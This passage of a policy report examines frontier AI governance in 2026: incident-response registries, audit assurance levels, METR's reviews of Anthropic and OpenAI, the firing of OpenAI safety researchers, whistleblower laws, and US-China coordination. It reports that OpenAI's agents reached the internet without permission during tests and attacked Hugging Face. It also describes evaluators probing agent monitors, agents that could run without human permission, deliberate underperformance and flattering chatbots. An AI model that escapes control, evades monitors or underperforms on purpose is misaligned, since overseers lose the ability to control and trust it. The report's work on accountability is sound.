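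Companies also like to keep their options open, because a developer that has promised to shut down a model under certain conditions has less room to bargain with regulators or respond to a rival. A trigger set too low causes false alarms that make people ignore the system, while one set too high lets harm accumulate. Mengesha points to experiments modelled on climate negotiations. When players did not know exactly where a catastrophic threshold lay, they stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they would all have preferred to cooperate.

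The paper's main remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or a better chance of winning government contracts. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

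The Hugging Face case suggests how this could help. If OpenAI had filed a plan to stop all hacking tests whenever an agent got onto the internet without permission, the unauthorised access in May would have been a reason to stop, six weeks before the break-in. At the least, the plan would have made it harder for the staff on call in June to decide that the test could continue. Hugging Face and OpenAI might also have connected their investigations sooner if each had known whom to call. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement could not serve this purpose, because Hugging Face, JFrog and Irregular are not members.

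The registry's usefulness would depend heavily on who wrote the scenarios. A panel might easily have imagined a model escaping, but it might not have thought of one testing company accidentally connecting four developers' models to the internet. Companies could also file plans so vague that they never had to act. A bond discourages that only if the triggers are precise and somebody outside the company can tell when one has been met. In May, only OpenAI's staff could have known. Rewarding good plans with lighter regulation is also risky, because a company could reduce the scrutiny it faces just by writing a good plan.

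Mengesha accepts that these incentive problems would ideally be handled by a strong institution that can verify and enforce promises, but argues that a registry could improve coordination even without one. The events of July give this argument some support. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, though no law required it to. Two days later Anthropic was searching its own records, and by the end of the month Irregular's other customers had been warned. But Google stayed silent for seven weeks, which shows how much still depended on each company's choice.

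## Can outside evaluators and company staff hold developers to account?

In late July and August 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are at risk of losing control of their AI systems, and one came from Redwood Research. Outside evaluators and employees can both check what a developer says about itself, and employees often know more. But both have reasons to be careful about what they say, because the developer decides what evaluators see and whether employees keep their jobs.

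### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model test measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a network or will lie to its user. An audit compares a company's practices with its own claims, the law or a recognised standard. An auditor might ask whether the company ran the tests it described, who approved the release and how well it guards its model weights.

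In 2026, the outside evaluator METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release and reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its staff also spent three weeks at a time trying to get past the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents, and found new weaknesses at both companies.

A model test can be accurate and still give the wrong impression of a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error, or judging the whole from one part. A company might submit its best-behaved model for testing while its own staff use a riskier one, or give the model new tools a week after the test. It might also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 happened during the developers' own tests, so an evaluator who examined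 only the finished products could have missed the danger.

### What evaluators can conclude from each kind of access

The public interface is the easiest form of access for outside evaluators to arrange, because any customer can use it. As in government tests, getting a model to produce something harmful is more informative than failing to. A working cyberattack shows that the model can write one, but a model that refuses 500 requests for one might still comply with a more cleverly worded request.

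With deeper access, an evaluator can switch off the safeguards, read the model's raw reasoning, train it further or examine its internal workings. This makes it easier to measure dangerous abilities and to notice when a model does badly on purpose. But this access doesn't show how the company uses the model or makes decisions about it.

To hold developers to account, outside evaluators need internal documents and interviews with staff. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, based partly on a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026), which had access to non-public material, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. Testing the model could not have revealed these weaknesses in the company's argument. METR agreed with Anthropic's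 conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish it.

Interviews can also help a company find problems it had missed. During one review, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about training methods that might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

Brundage and colleagues use differences like these to define four levels of assurance, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

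| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in policies | Practices that differ from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, company records and staff in several departments | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs, sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
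| 3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, even small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

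The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its examples of level 1 include METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

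The cost figures are loose estimates, but $1 million is only about 0.3% of the cost of a $300 million training run, so a leading developer could easily afford a level 2 audit. Finding enough qualified auditors and persuading companies to share their secrets are probably harder than paying for one. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, so they stand to benefit from greater demand for them.

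### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 resembled a level 2 audit in its length and the access METR had, though it covered only one risk. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next, models may become more capable faster than researchers can make them safe.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as Amodei had promised in his call for a slowdown. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also links the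 decision to the White House accord, which calls for an external auditor or evaluator.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

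Readers can check little of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose such removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust.

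The public still learned things from the audit that Anthropic had not disclosed. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

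METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But the evaluators thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version gave readers less reason to suspect this.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish?

METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies on other donors, who committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It does accept free use of the companies' models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, estimates that METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits.

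Donors may not want to pay for regular audits of every developer, and commercial auditors need fees. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. But its evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that also earns money by helping clients use Anthropic's models.

Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and people to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They also want to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. In other fields the limit is often 10 or 15 percent, which would be hard to meet in frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditor with four equally large clients and no other work would get 25 percent of its income from each.

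The developer normally chooses the evaluator and decides what it may examine. OpenAI, for example, did not let METR examine how the company had handled the incident. But METR did have some influence. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts.

A developer may also be able to leave an evaluation if it dislikes how it is going. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but could not make them very hard to stop. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, but could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't know whether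 a fifth company took part and then left.

None of the four companies had the right to approve that report as a whole, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledges that needing good relations with developers affected the report. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Evaluators are in a weak position because a developer can invite somebody else, and losing access would deprive them of much of their work.

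Confidentiality terms can forbid an evaluator from quoting its evidence even when they let it publish its conclusions. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from AI agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase others. Some evaluators can't say that they worked for a developer. Brundage and colleagues found that companies sometimes use evaluators without naming them, usually under contracts that the public can't read.

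Developers have good reason to worry about leaks from outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working in a developer's offices and leaving the data there. They can also publish a redacted report and give the complete one to a regulator, who can check whether the redactions hide anything important. In its October 2025 review, METR found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance, but the public had to rely on METR's judgment.

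### Private verifiers with government authority

Under the White House accord, nobody checks the auditors. One proposal is for governments to authorise private firms to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described such a system in 2019 as a "regulatory market". The nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar idea, and SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have put one version into law. A typical scheme has five steps:

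1. Lawmakers decide what developers must achieve, such as keeping the risk of catastrophic misuse very low.
2. A public body authorises private verifiers that can show they know how to check this.
3. A developer chooses a verifier, pays it and gives it access.
4. If the developer passes, it gets some legal protection, such as a defence against certain lawsuits over injury or property damage.
5. The public body checks the verifiers' work and can withdraw their authorisation.

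Legal protection gives developers a reason to take part without forcing them to. Private verifiers can also pay higher salaries than most governments and change their tests faster than lawmakers can change a statute. Verifiers might compete to find better ways of measuring danger. But if a verifier makes a mistake, people harmed by a certified model may find it harder to get compensation.

Verifiers might also compete to be lenient. Suppose a verifier earns $1 million a year from a developer that would otherwise stay for five years. If reporting a serious fault creates a 40 percent chance of losing that client immediately, reporting it costs the verifier $2 million on average. If losing its authorisation would cost it $20 million, the verifier is better off financially hiding the fault unless the government has more than a 10 percent chance of catching it. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar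 conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage investments, and they gave their highest ratings to many that later failed. Boeing likewise paid the employees who certified its aircraft on the government's behalf.

Better rules can make auditors more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan arranged for some factories' auditors to be assigned at random and paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it suggests that AI developers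 should not choose and pay their own verifiers.

Checking an AI verifier's work would be harder than remeasuring a factory's smoke. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is too early to talk of "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A lenient verifier could therefore defend almost any verdict on that risk as a matter of judgement. Cotra thinks researchers can't develop safety standards while they depend on opaque judgements. This makes Anthropic's later redactions more harmful, since other researchers couldn't use the missing evidence to develop better methods.

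The objection is weaker for simpler questions. A verifier can already check whether a company followed its release procedure or stored its model weights as promised, and a government inspector could repeat those checks. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms. They also support legal protection for people who do safety research or audits in good faith, which is different from protecting a developer because it has a certificate.

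### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Employees may be present when someone dismisses a warning, whereas outside evaluators visit only by arrangement. For example, the internal warnings that OpenAI executives reportedly disregarded were outside the scope of METR's investigation, and the public learned of them from a newspaper.

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The information allegedly went to an outside AI safety organisation.

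The researchers gave a different account in online posts and a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

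OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that its work required a high degree of trust.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company could enforce the rule more strictly because the help was unwelcome. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell whether it was dangerous or merely embarrassing. An independent reviewer with access to the files could settle much of the dispute without publishing them.

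The dismissals could make future evaluations less informative, whoever is right in the dispute. The three researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged OpenAI's staff from speaking freely about safety. An employee who isn't sure what they may tell METR will probably say less, and METR may never know what it missed. Developers could prevent some of this by giving staff and evaluators the same written rules on what they may discuss. METR continued to publish work on OpenAI despite the dispute, and on 22 October it released its findings on the weaknesses in the company's monitoring system.

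### Should worried employees leave?

Other employees had already resigned. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

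On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged others to follow, in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). There is a good case for leaving. Respected safety researchers help a developer recruit staff and reassure governments, even if its executives ignore their advice. People who leave can work for an evaluator, a regulator or a university, all of which are short of experts. Staff also cannot count on a safety team lasting. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the preparedness team was the third safety group OpenAI had broken up.

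The case for cautious employees staying at AI developers is that somebody has to run the tests and object when the results are bad. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own alignment tests, and no outside body had the power to make that decision. Outside evaluators also need insiders who can explain a company's data and tell them what to ask for. If all the cautious employees left, the developer would probably replace them with less cautious ones and carry on. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed although he puts the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. He considers current models low-risk.

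An employee's choice to stay or leave depends on whether they can still change decisions. Someone who can delay a release may do more good inside the company than outside it, while someone whose warnings never reach an executive gives up less influence by leaving. Employees who leave may still not be free to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to take away their vested shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after the press exposed it, but former employees still have to protect confidential information.

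### What whistleblower laws cover

Laws can protect employees from dismissal and other retaliation for reporting a danger, but only if they report the right kind of problem to the right people.

| | Whom does it protect? | What can they report? | To whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
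| New York's general labour law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Suspected illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, among others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public |
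| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, serious dangers to the public, and security lapses that could let somebody steal AI technology | Managers, federal officials and Congress |

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law's biggest gap is its narrow definition of an employee, which covers a safety researcher but not a contractor, or a programmer in another department who discovers that a model has escaped. California's general labour law protects that programmer for reporting a suspected violation of the law. It gives less protection if the conduct is dangerous but legal, which is common when few laws apply to AI.

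New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law covers more people than SB 53 and isn't limited to catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

EU law gives whistleblowers the broadest formal protection. The AI Office runs a secure website for anonymous reports, and people can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The whistleblower directive covers only breaches of law, but the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is broad enough that many dangerous practices would breach it. The main weakness is that most research staff at the leading developers work in the United States, and a European court would struggle to get an engineer in San Francisco their job back.

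Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would give employees in every state the same protection and stop companies from using confidentiality agreements to take it away. Like the other pending AI bills, it will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

None of these measures clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to METR. SB 53, New York's law and the federal bill cover reports to public authorities or people inside the company, and the EU treats disclosure to outsiders mainly as a last resort. Korbak, Wang and Balesni might therefore have trouble relying on SB 53 for protection even if everything they shared concerned a catastrophic risk. Legislators could extend protection to reports made to accredited evaluators, provided that the evaluators must keep dangerous details confidential.

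## How far do governments coordinate with one another?

Laws on testing, disclosure and whistleblowing apply only within a country's borders, but people almost everywhere can use a model that a company releases in California. Since 2023 governments have tried to coordinate through summits, a network of testing institutes, a G7 reporting scheme, two United Nations bodies and, in 2026, direct talks between the United States and China. None of these can order a developer to do anything. A Council of Europe treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the countries that ratify it, but it deals with human rights and democracy, exempts national security and sets no technical standards for frontier models.

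### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focused on the most serious risks from the most capable models. Its declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and both the United States and China signed it. Governments there also commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | Who didn't | Main subject |
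|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No leading AI power | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Severe risks, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | United States, Britain | Jobs, energy and AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | No leading AI power | Access to AI and economic development |

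The Seoul summit went furthest on safety. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and ministers said they would work out the point at which a model's risks become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but France gave that meeting a broader theme, and its closing statement contained no such thresholds. Britain declined to sign partly because the statement said too little about national security. The United States had almost the opposite objection, with Vice President JD Vance telling the summit that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

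India won nearly everyone's agreement by keeping the wording general and voluntary. The United States signed without changing its mind about international rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

The number of signatories roughly tripled across the summits while the commitments became weaker, so a long list of signatures is poor evidence of coordination. The summits' other results were more useful, such as the scientific review, the companies' deadline for safety frameworks and the network of institutes. The summits have also become less frequent. Six months passed between the first two and a year between the last two, and Switzerland will host the next one in 2027.

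### Institutes that test the same models

The network of national AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member, although Belfield noted that year that its leadership had committed to creating its own institute.

In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The change suited the American government, which disliked the word. The new name also described the members' work fairly well, since they had been learning how to measure models in the same way.

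Governments have coordinated by testing AI models together. In the first joint test, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They measured its general knowledge, its ability in several languages and how often it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. Small differences in how each team set up the test changed the scores. Two institutes may therefore disagree about whether a model is safe only because they tested it differently.

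Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Both people and another AI model graded the answers.

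Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in the other languages than in English, and the gap varied by type of harm. Human and AI graders also disagreed more in some languages than in others. Suppose human graders find 80 out of 100 answers in Telugu safe, and the AI grader mistakes ten of the unsafe ones for safe. The automated score is then 90, and a real weakness may look negligible. The testers also found that literal translations could miss the cultural context that makes a request harmful.

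A third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cyberattacks. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents and were less interested in ranking the models.

Smaller members of the network get methods they could not have developed alone. They don't get early access to the leading models, because developers give that access to individual governments rather than to the network. The White House's request in September 2026 to keep new models from British testers showed how easily Washington can interfere even with a close ally's arrangements.

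### What companies tell the G7

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting scheme based on the code in February 2025. Companies answer questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations filed the first reports that April, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several large Japanese companies and some much smaller firms.

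The scheme gives people in countries without a disclosure law some information about AI companies, and it lets a company answer one set of questions for several governments. But the answers are mostly free text about the company as a whole. If one developer wrote three pages on how it tests for cyber risks and another wrote three lines, readers still couldn't tell which had tested its newest model more thoroughly. The OECD does not audit the answers, so readers have to trust them, as they do the companies' other statements about themselves.

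Officials updated the scheme in May 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now draws on additional sources of data, and that efforts are under way to make more use of the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents. Common categories would help, since nobody can add up incidents that each country defines differently. The G7's leaders showed less interest. At their June meeting in Évian, they had lunch with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, but their final texts didn't mention the process.

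### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all member states. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The panel presented its first report in July. It found that the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. It also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Leaving them out may help the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree with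 each other, but those governments still have to deal with a problem the panel described, that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, academics and campaigners. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom.

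Organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. A government with no specialists can't test a model or enforce a safety rule, so many countries have to put capacity first whatever they think about the risks. Governments that mainly want cheaper chips would also favour this ranking. Both motives probably played a part, but they would lead to different spending. Training people to evaluate models serves safety directly, while building another data centre may not.

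Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among specialists later that month. Several were optimistic on balance, and more than one called the Geneva session the first real chance for poorer countries to influence the direction of AI governance. Others found it abstract. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

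The United States and China were meanwhile each building smaller groups. At a conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Specialists in the same discussion noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and called it more of an "optics exercise" than a set of commitments. The American group, Pax Silica, had 24 signatories by the end of June and focuses on chip and mineral supplies. Neither group focuses mainly on safety, and some of the specialists feared that together they would push other countries to choose a side.

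### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China then announced an AI dialogue without setting a date, while the United States at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

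Former American officials think renewed AI talks with China would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States, which limits how frank either side will be.

The talks became more specific after the summer's hacking incidents. In September the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

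The White House said the US and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI.

More seriously, nobody has said what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

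People have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and took over servers in China, Beijing might take this for an attack, and a quick call from Washington could prevent a dangerous response. But Washington would first have to know about the escape, which is less certain than knowing about its own missile launch. OpenAI needed weeks to understand what its own agents were doing in 2026, and American law gave it little obligation to tell the federal government. The channel will therefore work only as well as each country's own incident reporting, and it may not work at all for an open-weight model that a stranger has downloaded and modified.

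On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a significant step if it meant sharing methods for detecting whether a model could help with biological weapons, for example. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent instead stressed an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

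Bessent described this agreement in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much narrower because it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a person had approved the operation. Neither version includes a way to check compliance.

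The United States and China remained rivals throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

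### Does it take a disaster?

These efforts have produced little, which fits the view of Wilkinson and colleagues, who expect lasting rules to follow a crisis. In a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, they argue that the United States gains little from binding its companies through a treaty because it can regulate them at home if it wants to, and that China cannot accept inspectors who would see confidential model weights and training methods. They add that other countries are less willing to support strict rules because they worry about losing access to the technology, and that the UN's need for consensus tends to reduce any text to what the least willing member will accept.

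Past crises give the argument some support. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, governments adopted a treaty requiring them to report accidents that could send radiation across a border. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international rules for banks. But the response to Covid-19 was disjointed, so a crisis is not enough on its own. Governments also don't always need one. Chatham House's own example of good preparation is a 2016 agreement, reached without any sudden catastrophe, to phase down a group of gases used in refrigeration.

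It is hard to judge whether the events of 2026 support the paper's thesis. In March the paper described international discussions as at a standstill, but six months later the two main rivals agreed on an incident channel. That counts against a strong version of the thesis, particularly since China had announced the dialogue in May, before the summer's worst incidents. However, Wilkinson and colleagues did allow for limited coordination in narrow areas, and a channel with no agreed threshold is far from a durable agreement. The thesis may also be impossible to disprove, because its defenders can always say that an incident wasn't bad enough.

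Chatham House wants governments to prepare agreements before a disaster, in separate parts that they could combine to suit whatever happens. Governments would also agree on "red lines" that trigger a response, and give the network of institutes a formal role in emergencies, with teams of experts from allied countries ready to help. Chernobyl is one reason to think such preparation could help. Governments were able to agree on a reporting treaty within five months of the accident partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published guidelines on the subject the year before.

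The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* takes a more hopeful view of what governments can do without a crisis. It argues that plenty of principles already exist but too few institutions can carry them out, and that technical cooperation "need not wait" for political agreement. It proposes common formats for reporting incidents, shared testing methods and a loose federation of institutes. It compares this approach to the internet, which works through shared standards without a central authority.

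The joint tests are good evidence for this view, since they continued through a change of American government and a change of name. They also show its limits, because agreeing on how to grade an answer in Telugu harms nobody's interests, while telling a rival about a dangerous capability might. The internet comparison is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Computer networks adopted common standards because each gained by connecting to the others, but a developer or government may gain by hiding an AI incident.

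Both proposals would strengthen the institutes and the exchange of information now. They differ mainly on how much this work can achieve before something goes badly wrong.

### An atomic agency for AI

Belfield's 2024 paper is much more ambitious. It sets out four institutions that would reinforce one another:

1. Each country regulates its own frontier developers, at first by requiring notice of large training runs and later perhaps by approving them.
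2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, checks that these national systems meet a common standard. It also promotes research and helps countries share the benefits of AI.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system cannot import the most advanced chips.
4. The United States, its allies and companies train the largest models together in a joint project.

The plan depends on AI chips coming from very few suppliers, which should make them easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control. Chips may also be easier to monitor than software. In one scheme, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip busy with an undeclared training run may fail to answer in time. If 1 percent of the chips were secretly in use, 300 challenges would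 have a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one. The auditor never sees what the chips are computing, which might ease China's objection to inspectors. But the method misses any chip that isn't on the register.

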